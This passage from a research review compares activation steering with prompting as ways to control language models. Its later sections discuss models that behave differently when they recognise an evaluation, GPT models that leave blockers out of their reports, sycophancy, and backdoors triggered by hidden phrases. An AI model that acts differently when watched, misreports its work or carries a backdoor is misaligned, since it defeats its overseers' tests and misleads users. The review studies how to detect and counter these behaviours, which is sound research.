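The elicitation hypothesis is about outputs, which *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) studied directly. The paper borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with moving a system into a desired condition. For a given text and a limit of k tokens, the reachable set contains every output that some prompt of at most k tokens, placed before the text, will make the model produce when it always chooses its most likely next token.

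They tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B on Wikipedia passages, using search algorithms to look for a prompt that would make a chosen token come next. On 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens, prompts of ten tokens or fewer produced the actual next token over 97% of the time. When the target was one of the model's 75 most likely next tokens, the searches succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the full range of likelihood rankings, Falcon-7B's success rate was 46%.

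The failures don't show that those tokens are unreachable, since the search may have missed a prompt or ten tokens may have been too few. The successes are more informative. Among the tokens that prompts could make Falcon-7B produce, the unlikely ones did not need longer prompts than the likely ones, and a few prompt tokens were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely continuations the most likely. This weakens the argument from eloquent mathematics, which assumes that text that is improbable under ordinary conditions stays improbable under every prompt. But Bhargava and colleagues controlled only one token of output, far less than a page of elegant proofs. Their algorithms could also use meaningless strings that no person would think to write.

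They also proved a limit for one self-attention layer. The layer's output at a token mixes contributions from the prompt and from the existing text. To reach a target output, the prompt has to cancel whatever part of the text's contribution points away from the target. If that part has length p, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target when

p > kγ

where γ depends on the layer's weights, the existing text and the maximum size of a token's vector. With p = 3 and γ = 0.5, five tokens are too few. The formula no longer excludes six, and it excludes less and less as the prompt grows.

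*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer negative results for complete models. Some of them follow from counting. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are 100 two-token prompts and 1,000 three-token answers, so for any given question there are at least 900 answers that no two-token prompt can produce. Longer prompts avoid this limit but face another when one prompt must serve many questions. Yu and colleagues prove that for some sets of questions, every transformer has some combination of answers that no single prompt of manageable length can produce. As the prompt grows, the model's outputs for different questions become more alike. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and the same last token.

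These proofs cover arbitrary answers, including random strings, so they don't identify any useful behavior that prompts can't produce. Yu and colleagues also show that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. There may be many outputs that some prompt would produce, but for which nobody can find that prompt. An operator who has a working steering vector for one of these outputs has a practical reason to use it.

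Some direct evidence suggests that continuous inputs can produce more outputs than words can. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prompted LLaMA-7B with each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and got 24,426 different completions. They then replaced the token's vector with vectors that didn't have to correspond to a word, and an incomplete search found 46,812 different ten-token continuations. This intervention is close to steering at the bottom layer. However, the comparison covers only single-token prompts, and there are about a billion possible two-token prompts.

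### What a prefix cannot change

Petrov and colleagues also studied how a prefix placed before a text can affect a model's attention. Their analysis covers any prefix, whether words or learned vectors that the operator inserts at every layer. A prompt is one kind of prefix, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to prompts.

Attention gives each earlier token a share, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose a token gives 0.6 of its attention to "salad", 0.3 to "bowl" and 0.1 to the rest. If a prefix attracts half of the attention, the shares become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. "Salad" still gets twice as much as "bowl". With a one-token prefix that takes a share a, the layer's output changes from t to

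t′ = (1 − a)t + as

where s is a fixed vector that depends on the prefix. The prefix shrinks the original output and adds something in a constant direction, much as steering would. Only the amount varies with the content.

Petrov and colleagues trained tiny transformers to see what this prevents. A one-layer model learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights taught it descending order with 85% accuracy, while a learned prefix scored 0%, because descending order requires attending to the large numbers first. In a second model, trained on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two), prefixes selected the intended task with at least 90% accuracy. In a 40-layer model with the same training, a prefix could combine two skills, sorting numbers and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy, but a prefix scored only 1% on an unfamiliar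 task, counting how often each number occurs. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills the model already has, but can't teach it new ones that need different attention patterns.

The strict result applies to a single layer. A prefix alters the activations that the next layer reads, so it can change attention there. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found that prefixes change attention patterns considerably in large, deep models, and they reject fixed attention as the explanation for prefixes' poor performance there. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, reports a later proof that a pretrained transformer with the right prefix can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting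 Random Transformers*, prove that learned input vectors can do this for a broad class of functions even in a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights. Both results allow the vectors to take any value, so neither applies to prompts made of words.

It would be a mistake to read the limits of prefixes as strengths of steering. Petrov and colleagues compare prefixes with retraining, and a constant steering vector has much the same weakness. Leaving out rescaling and position information, the attention score between a reading token i and an earlier token j is hᵢ · Mhⱼ, where the matrix M comes from the head's weights. If the operator adds v to both activations, the score becomes

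hᵢ · Mhⱼ + hᵢ · Mv + v · Mhⱼ + v · Mv

The second and fourth terms are the same for every j, so they don't affect the attention shares. The third raises the scores of some earlier tokens equally for every token that attends to them. The first, which determines how particular tokens pair up, is unchanged. Petrov and colleagues find terms of the same form when they work out how a prefix in one layer affects attention in the next, although the prefix also rescales the original pairing. Turner and colleagues likewise doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill.

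Steering may have an advantage in long texts. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of prefixes to competition with the input for attention, in which lengthening either one weakens the influence of the other. When they replaced the prefix with a learned term that the model adds to the attention output, outside this competition, accuracy rose by an average of 29.4 percentage points across six tests with few training examples. A steering vector also avoids the competition, because the operator adds it at full strength however long the text becomes. For ordinary prompts, Yu and colleagues prove that the prompt's average effect on each token's probability shrinks toward zero as a fixed answer gets much longer than the prompt. In real use, though, the answer isn't fixed, so a prompt that changes the first sentence also changes the text from which the model continues. Zhu and Zhu's success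 with steering a single token shows that such an early change can have a lasting effect.

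## The view that the winner depends on the behavior and the vector

Researchers who hold the third view think the better method for a particular task depends on the behavior and on how the operator makes the vector. Prompting's lead on AxBench and the proof about unreachable states don't show which method that will be. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviors in one model. Heyman and Vandeputte studied what prompts do inside a model and used what they learned to make a vector that could compete with a prompt.

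### Fifty behaviors in one model

Bas and Novak used Llama 3.1 8B. Their behaviors included personality traits such as extraversion, misalignment traits such as deception and power seeking, persona archetypes such as a pirate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and stylistic features such as capital letters. For each behavior, they wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for the opposite or a neutral answer. They combined these with 20 questions to make a difference-in-means vector at layer 15. The competing prompt was one line before the question, "You are" followed by a description of the persona. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed the behavior, from 0 to 100.

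| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment traits | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style were mixed. Steering produced double spacing reliably but often did worse than the prompt at capital letters.

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. Neuroticism affects how a model answers any question, and a single direction in the activations may be enough to represent it. To answer as Marie Curie, the model also needs facts, such as that she discovered radium. They argue that a vector can shift the style of an answer but can't supply these facts unless something in the context has already brought them up, as a prompt containing Curie's name does.

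The 38-point gap on public figures is too wide to dismiss, but the experiment can't show that knowledge is the cause. Bas and Novak made every vector with difference-in-means, one of the weaker methods on AxBench, and used the same layer for all of them. They acknowledge that other layers might work better for the behaviors that steered badly.

Steering's lead on dispositions is less certain. It is 2.9 points across the five personality traits and 1.9 points across the misalignment traits. One misalignment trait, hallucination, scored more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting. If that figure refers to the prompted Llama model, as the category averages do, then the other misalignment traits must have scored lower on average with steering. A damaged model can also show hallucination by accident, since a confused answer often contains false statements.

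Steering badly damaged the answers. Their average relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and their average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials, so they may include coefficients that were too strong. In a separate sweep, the traits peaked at modest coefficients, while quality fell steadily as the coefficient increased. Even so, the category scores compare how much of the trait each method produced without holding coherence equal.

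The one-line prompt was also a weak baseline. On the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Heyman and Vandeputte used prompts written to bring out evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which produced an average trait score of 95.7. A difference-in-means vector scored 30.2 after they lowered its coefficient until the answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The two experiments differ in their traits and in details of the scoring, but the gap is so large that it is doubtful the vector's small lead on misalignment would remain with a better prompt and a coherence requirement.

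Bas and Novak tested whether the size of the difference between the average activations with and without a behavior predicts how well that behavior will steer. It had almost no correlation with the trait score (r = −0.045). Braun and colleagues had found that steering was more reliable when the two groups of activations were clearly separate. The results are compatible, because two averages can be far apart while the individual examples vary so widely that the groups overlap.

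### Turning a prompt into a vector

Heyman and Vandeputte asked when a constant vector could exactly reproduce an instruction's effect on the activations. The effect would always have to point in one direction and have the same size at every token.

The second assumption fails. In sycophantic answers from Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction had a strong effect at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn toward or away from flattery, but almost none at many other tokens. The effect also varied by layer, and some layers contributed very little after the first few tokens of the question.

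Heyman and Vandeputte kept the first assumption but replaced the second with the assumption that the strength of the effect at a token can be calculated from the token's own activation. This is plausible because a token's attention to the instruction depends on a dot product between numbers computed from the token's activation and numbers computed from the instruction. If the instruction never changes, training can find a fixed list of numbers to stand in for it.

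They call the resulting method Prompt Steering Replacement, or PSR. It changes an activation h to

h' = h + α λ(h) v

where

λ(h) = max(0, h · w + b)

As before, v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient that the operator sets. The new term, λ(h), sets the strength for each token using a learned vector w and a learned number b. Suppose w is (1, 0), b is −2, v is (0, 3) and α is 1. A token with the activation (4, 1) has a λ of 2, so its activation becomes (4, 7). A token with the activation (1, 5) has a λ of 0, so its activation doesn't change. ReFT-r1 adds the same amount at every token.

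PSR can act at one layer or at all of them, with a separate v, w and b for each layer. To train it for a personality trait, Heyman and Vandeputte combined five instructions with 20 questions and had the model write ten answers to each combination. They discarded every answer that a judge scored below 50 out of 100 for the trait or for coherence. They then ran the remaining answers through the model twice, once with the instruction and once with PSR in its place, and adjusted v, w and b to minimize the mean squared difference between the two sets of activations. In an alternative version, they instead trained PSR to make the retained answers more probable, without using the activations.

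### Results against prompting

Heyman and Vandeputte tested evil, sycophancy and hallucination on new questions and compared the methods at the coherence level that prompting produced. For each steering method, they searched for the coefficients that brought coherence just above and just below this level, then interpolated the trait score between them. All the trained methods in the table learned by matching activations.

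| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

PSR at all layers beat the prompt on every model, by only about one point on the two Llama models but by 12 points on Qwen. Varying the strength from token to token helped a lot when steering a single layer but much less when steering every layer. At all layers, constant-strength vectors did almost as well as PSR on Qwen and better on the smaller Llama. Most of the improvement over ordinary steering therefore came from training the vectors and applying them at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can redistribute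 the effect of constant steering to the tokens where a prompt would have acted.

On AxBench, PSR at all layers scored higher than prompting on both Gemma-2-2B (0.871 vs. 0.731) and Gemma-2-9B (1.120 vs. 1.075). Its answers contained more of the concept but were less relevant and slightly less fluent. On the 2B model, PSR scored 1.06 for concept and 1.43 for relevance, while prompting scored 0.72 and 1.76. The 9B model showed the same pattern with smaller gaps.

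Yang and colleagues reran PSR on the 2B model with their own training data and 50 concepts. Compared with the unsteered model, PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points out of 2 and lowered relevance by 0.48. Their prompts raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. When the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, PSR kept 92% of its gain in the overall score, while prompting kept all of its own.

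The third test used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a script can check, such as writing without commas. Matching activations worked worse on this test than training on the answers alone, so the table gives results for the latter. The figures are the percentage of answers that followed the instruction.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
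| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting plus PSR at one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

The two methods were close on three models, and prompting was far ahead on Gemma-2-9B. Five of the 12 types of instruction contain a detail that changes from request to request, such as the number of sections to write. A single vector for "write in sections" can't specify how many. Without those five types, PSR led by 5 to 11 points on every model except Gemma-2-9B, where prompting still led by 7. Combining the methods gave much better results than prompting alone, although coherence on Mistral-7B fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

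For several types of instruction, training barely reduced the difference between PSR's activations and the prompt's. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a single direction per layer can't capture what the prompt does in those cases. This makes the conditional view easier to test than the distinction between dispositions and knowledge does. A vector should do well when the matching instruction's effect lies mostly along one direction, and researchers can measure this before they try to steer.

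### Why beating the prompt doesn't mean going beyond it

PSR learns from answers that the model wrote under a prompt, after a judge has removed the failures. It can therefore beat the prompt's average by being more consistent, even if none of its answers is stronger than the prompt's best. Suppose a prompt yields ten answers, of which seven score 95 for the trait and three score 15. The average is 71, close to prompting's result on Qwen. The filter removes the three failures, so a method that imitated the other seven perfectly would average 95.

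Heyman and Vandeputte say this is why PSR can in principle outperform prompting on average. An operator might get a similar gain by generating several prompted answers and keeping the best one, though this would take more computation. They don't include that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the filter and how much from steering. They also limit PSR to single instructions and don't offer it as a replacement for a full system prompt.

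The activations also support the interpretation that PSR does well by staying near states that a prompt can produce. On Llama-3.2-3B, from layer 10 onward, PSR applied at all layers came closer to the effect of a sycophancy instruction than paraphrases of that instruction did.

AxBench is a partial exception because a stronger model wrote its training answers. PSR could learn from 72 of these answers to express a concept more fully than Gemma does when prompted. But the benchmark has only one prompt per concept, so a better prompt might eliminate PSR's lead.

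### Where the vector comes from

Vectors steer better when their activations come from just before the behavior, according to *Where Steering Signals Come From*, which compared six sources across 20 targets. The targets included mentioning an ordinary thing such as coffee, using many emojis, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. For the emoji target, the source text could be an instruction to use emojis followed by a question, the same text with an emoji-filled answer, or the answer alone. The researchers took the activation at the last token or averaged it over all tokens. An answer counted as a success if it showed the target and remained readable.

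Vectors taken from the last token of the instruction and question worked best, with an average success rate of 0.476. Averaging activations over the prompt and answer together gave 0.426, and averaging over the answer alone gave 0.198, so text full of emojis was the worst source for a vector meant to produce emojis. According to the paper, the activation at the last token before the answer reflects what the model is preparing to write, while activations from the answer mostly reflect what it has already written.

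Tasks such as giving the opposite of a word allow a cleaner test because the task is complete once the answer appears. For example, when the prompt was "big", vectors taken just before the answer "small" steered far better than vectors taken from text that already contained "small". In a further test on Gemma-2-9B, the researchers took a vector made from prompts and answers together and removed its component along the direction found just before the answer. The vector's success rate fell from 0.521 to 0.305.

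Subtracting a more closely matched text also improved the vectors. The source text contained an instruction, three worked examples and a last exchange whose answer stopped just before the target. Subtracting the activation for that last exchange on its own removed the effects of the question and the chat format. On Gemma-2-9B, this raised the success rate of averaged vectors from 0.601 with ordinary negative examples to 0.863.

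All these figures are the best results over many combinations of layers and strengths, so they overstate what an operator would get from settings chosen beforehand. The experiment also did not compare steering with prompting. It does suggest that difference-in-means can score higher than the results of about 30 in Heyman and Vandeputte's table. Heyman and Vandeputte made those vectors with code from an earlier study of persona traits, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* gives as an example of averaging over tokens.

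However, Braun compared seven formats, some that included the answer and some that stopped before it, and found no clear winner. In those multiple-choice tests the whole behavior is a single letter, so it may matter less whether the model is about to answer or has already answered.

### Which tokens to steer

Which tokens receive the vector affects how large the coefficient can be. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the largest coefficient for a Gemma model was 3 when the vector was added to every token, 5 for every prompt token, and 50 for either the last prompt token or the output tokens. Comparing positions at the same coefficient would therefore mean very little.

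Steering only some tokens can keep most of the effect. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues steered each token with a fixed probability, using vectors built from SAE features. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic language. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of the tokens kept over 75% of the effect. Random steering beat a carefully written prompt at some steering probability in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was sadness on Gemma-2-2B.

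In a follow-up, *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues tested ways to choose which tokens to steer. One version steers only the tokens whose activations point least toward the target. Another also accounts for recent tokens, so it steers more when the text has been drifting away from the target. When only a small share of tokens were steered, these methods had two to three times the effect of random selection. With about half of the tokens steered, the second version recovered 89% to 92% of the full effect on the two emotions.

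Selective steering also did less damage than steering every token. On ordinary requests to Gemma-2-2B, the vector against toxicity raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2 when added at every token, but only to 24.5 when the first version steered half of them. Two judges preferred these selectively steered answers to unsteered ones 57% and 56% of the time, but preferred answers written under a safety prompt 42% and 46% of the time. The paper describes both of its models as base models, so the prompt was at a disadvantage if they had no training to follow instructions.

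*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* tested a more extreme choice on instruction-tuned models. Its method adds a trained vector to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and to none of the answer. Two at each end gave the best balance between concept and quality. Training sets the coefficient along with the vector, so the operator doesn't have to tune it for each concept. These are the AxBench scores, with 100 concepts for Qwen and 500 for the others:

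| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Vector at every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Vector at a few prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Steering at a few tokens beat steering at every token on each model, and it beat prompting on the smallest and largest models. But prompting did better than the same vectors on arithmetic problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Qwen solved 97% of these problems without any request for a concept, 93% when the prompt asked for one, 79% with steering at a few prompt tokens, and 7% with steering at every token. Prompting also had the best overall steering score on these problems, 1.47, compared with 1.08 for steering at a few tokens.

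## Trained-in behavior that persists after an instruction to stop

Most of the comparisons so far tested how well methods add something to ordinary answers, such as a concept or a personality trait. An operator may instead want to remove a habit the model already has, and telling the model to stop doesn't always work. Steering is a natural alternative because it can act on the activations behind the habit whether or not the model follows the instruction.

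Training makes a response more probable in certain contexts, and an instruction is only one part of the context. Suppose training has given the habitual response a score 6 points above the alternative, so the model chooses it 99.8% of the time. If an instruction to stop cuts the lead by 4 points, the model still chooses it 88% of the time. A steering vector that cuts the lead by 8 points lowers that to 12%, but a better instruction might do the same.

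An instruction can also address the wrong cause. Telling a model not to flatter the user may do little if the model agrees with the user because it treats their claim as evidence. Some habits, such as endless repetition, interfere with following any instruction.

Instructions do reduce some other trained-in habits. In two of OpenAI's tests, its GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions. Researchers therefore have to establish separately whether each trained-in behavior persists after an instruction to stop.

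### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares steering and prompting on the same behavior, using several well-written instructions. It also needs a control for the steering vector, because any large disturbance to the activations can stop a fragile behavior, just as it can stop the model from writing sensible text. A drop in the behavior therefore doesn't show that the vector's direction matters.

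The usual control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. It changes the activation by the same amount, but moves it much less along the steering direction. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/√n, positive or negative. For activations of 1,024 numbers, the random vector therefore moves the activation only about 3% as far along the steering direction as the steering vector does. If both vectors stop the behavior equally well, the steering vector's direction didn't matter.

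A single random vector may have an unusually large or small effect by chance, so it is better to test many and look at the spread. Suppose the random vectors' effects on a behavior score have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A steering vector that changes the score by 0.4 points is then within the range expected from random vectors, while a change of 5 points is ten standard deviations out.

### Evaluation awareness

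Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can undermine safety tests, because a model may behave well only when it recognizes one. Developers usually measure it by having a second model look for remarks about testing in the first model's written reasoning, but a model can recognize a test without remarking on it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked about an interaction afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but the rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

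Testers would like to switch off a model's recognition that it is being evaluated and see how it behaves. To study whether steering can do this, researchers train model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known property. Hua, Qin and colleagues trained one to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code during evaluations but not in real use. It also learned to treat any contact with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. The team made steering vectors by contrasting prompts that describe an evaluation with prompts that describe real use. Donnelly and colleagues report that steering toward real use reduced the type hints.

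Donnelly and colleagues built a more general version by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional series of models, X100, that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most of the model's written reasoning about tests and the sign. The researchers then counted how often the sign appeared when the system prompt only identified the model as an X100, when it added that the model was in deployment, and when it added that the interaction was not an evaluation. They compared these prompts with the most effective vector they found that didn't hurt performance, one of Hua and colleagues'. They added it at six layers, each time at 12% of the typical activation size. The table gives the percentage of answers containing the sign for six of their 14 sets of questions.

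| Questions | Nothing added | "Deployment" prompt | "Not an evaluation" prompt | Vector toward deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| SG-Bench (jailbreaks) | 19.8 | 15.7 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
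| EvalAwareBench | 11.7 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The vector beat the "deployment" prompt on all 14 sets. Against the "not an evaluation" prompt, it won on one set by a tenth of a point, tied on three and lost on ten. Anyone who tested only the "deployment" prompt would have concluded that the behavior persists despite instructions and that steering works better. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that this prompt was weak because a deployed model can still be evaluated, so the prompt didn't contradict the cues in the questions.

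Prompting was also stronger at raising the rate. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a prompt stating that the interaction was an evaluation raised the rate from 5.0% to 94.3%, while steering toward evaluation raised it to 40.8%. The vector could move the rate both up and down, so it probably did not work merely by damaging the model.

This organism's behavior is easy to change with a prompt because it depends on conspicuous cues, such as multiple-choice formats, and the prompt only had to change how the organism interpreted the situation. The same prompt might not work on a model that has learned not to rely on assurances about testing.

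The vector that steered successfully was a poor detector of the state it changed. A reading along its direction just before the model began its reasoning predicted the sign with a median score of 0.485 across four sets of questions, where guessing would give 0.5. The best of the ten directions tested for prediction scored 0.661. In AxBench, by contrast, the linear probe was excellent at detection but very weak at steering.

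A tester can also remove text from the prompt. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open models in scenarios where an AI agent could misbehave. Deleting the system prompt's metacognitive instructions, which ask the model to reflect on its own thinking or situation, eliminated evaluation awareness even in capable models. Testing only additions to a fixed system prompt therefore understates what prompting can do.

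For models without such special training, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that linear probes could tell real evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B and correctly classified current safety tests as evaluations. It is less certain that removing this recognition changes a model's behavior. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steered reasoning models toward and away from test awareness and found effects on safety-related behavior, but Donnelly and colleagues note that the size and even the direction of these effects varied between models. They also cite an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or deleting remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models had at most a small effect on the answers.

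### Sycophancy

The earlier comparisons by Panickssery and colleagues and by Heyman and Vandeputte measured how well prompts and vectors could increase sycophancy, but developers usually want to reduce it. The standard explanation for sycophancy is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings teaches the model to give answers that win approval.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose a different explanation for factual sycophancy, or going along with a user's false claim. They suggest that models revise their answers based on information in the conversation, which is often useful, but give the user's unsupported claim too much weight. In multiple-choice tests on four commercial models, a wrong answer from an apparently credible source swayed the models far more often than the same answer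 from the user.

They also told the models that only factual correctness counted and that a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false claim still shifted the answers about as much as when the user could see them. If the models changed their answers only to win the user's approval, hiding the answers from the user should have reduced the shift.

Persistent trained-in behavior causes trouble for both prompting and steering. Shapira and colleagues tested two system prompts against sycophancy on commercial models and two open ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and also tried activation steering on the open models. For each version, they measured how often the model adopted an answer suggested by the user and how often it adopted the same answer from a source described as trustworthy. On half of the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggested one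 was right, so a good model should have accepted the suggestion from a reliable source.

The prompts and the steering lowered both rates together, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones. A similar pattern appeared between models without any intervention. Claude Opus 5 looked less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's suggestion 21% of the time compared with 78%. But Opus 5 was also much harder to correct, adopting the suggestion 27% of the time when it came from a more credible source, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

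Shapira and colleagues tested whether sycophancy and accepting corrections from reliable sources depend on the same weights. They looked for weights whose removal would make sycophantic answers less likely without disturbing ordinary ones, and set 1,000 of them to zero, about one in ten million of the model's weights. Sycophancy fell on new questions and new phrasings, and general abilities stayed close to normal. The model also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, although the researchers had not used such corrections to choose the weights. When they selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the original selection with different samples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviors depend on only some of the same weights.

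As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size, which also left general abilities largely unchanged. This serves the same purpose as a random vector in a steering experiment. When the questions or phrasings changed, steering vectors reduced sycophancy less reliably than removing the targeted weights did.

The comparison therefore has to measure both sycophancy and whether the model still accepts a well-supported correction. In principle, an instruction can tell the model to resist bare assertions but accept good evidence, while a constant vector pushes equally hard in both cases. But the prompts in this experiment mentioned only the user, and they also reduced useful updating.

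### Repetition in a small model

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, 93% of its attempts reached the 32,768-token limit without an answer, even though the software penalized tokens that had already appeared.

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's mathematics without training it. Astra found the looping and changed 0.016% of the weights, which raised the MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues present this as a new way to program networks through their weights. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reply that the edit is a special case of activation steering.

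The algebra supports the reply, as Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains. Astra wrote four short passages of productive reasoning and a looping version of each, and made a difference-in-means vector that points toward the looping texts. Scaled to length 1, this vector is the loop direction, u. The output of an MLP is a sum of fixed vectors wⱼ, each multiplied by a number aⱼ that changes from token to token. Astra changed some of the fixed vectors to

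wⱼ' = wⱼ − α(u · wⱼ)u

Suppose u is (1, 0) and wⱼ is (2, 5). With α = 1, the new vector is (0, 5), which no longer pushes toward looping. With α = 6, it is (−10, 5), which pushes away from it. The effect on the residual stream is

h' = h − αsu

where s is the sum of aⱼ(u · wⱼ) over the edited vectors. This is steering along u with a strength that varies by token, much like Heyman and Vandeputte's PSR. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe every MLP neuron in these terms, as a steering vector that the context turns up or down.

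On training problems, the unedited model scored about 9%. Editing every vector in two layers along the loop direction gave 33% with α = 1 and 48% with α = 3. One of Astra's checks used a random direction instead, which gave 12.5%. The final version edited only the 64 vectors per layer that contributed most to looping, with α = 6, and scored 55%. Each figure comes from a fresh batch of problems, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the loop direction and the random one is large.

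Astra spent about eight hours choosing which vectors to change and by how much. Barry replaced that search with an optimization that favors a strong push away from u on looping tokens and almost none on productive ones. Changing eight vectors per layer was then enough to score 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests. The score was 47.8% when the loop direction came from the model's own reasoning instead of Astra's invented passages. Wang, Hsu and colleagues also found that the invented passages worked better, by what they call a substantial margin.

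A fixed vector can work too. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned only the few weights that mattered most for correct answers and found that the changes were concentrated around activation values that barely vary. If one of these values is always about 7, adding 0.1 to a weight that multiplies it adds about 0.7 to the result at every token, whatever the text. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to these positions. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, fine-tuning the selected weights raised accuracy from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%, while fine-tuning 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave 16.3%.

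With the full 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% in Syed's tests, and the fine-tuned edits scored about 46%. Combining Astra's edit with one of the others at half strength raised the score to 62.2% and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone, so neither edit by itself had removed all the looping that a simple intervention could remove.

Looping is the clearest of these cases for steering, because the effect is large, random changes don't produce it, and several teams reproduced it. But the edits were compared only with the unedited model, random changes and fine-tuning, not with an instruction to stop repeating. There is some reason to expect such an instruction to fail. The unedited model passed only 21% of the instructions in IFEval, which Astra's edit raised to 62%, and a model that loops while trying to follow other instructions probably won't follow one to stop looping.

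The improvement also depends on the model already having an ability that its looping had hidden. Astra could not meaningfully improve the mathematical performance of Gemma 3 270M, another small model, which rarely loops.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behavior that training has tied to a trigger, such as writing insecure code whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. Someone who tampers with a model can install one, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A user who suspects a backdoor might hope to switch it off by steering, without identifying the trigger.

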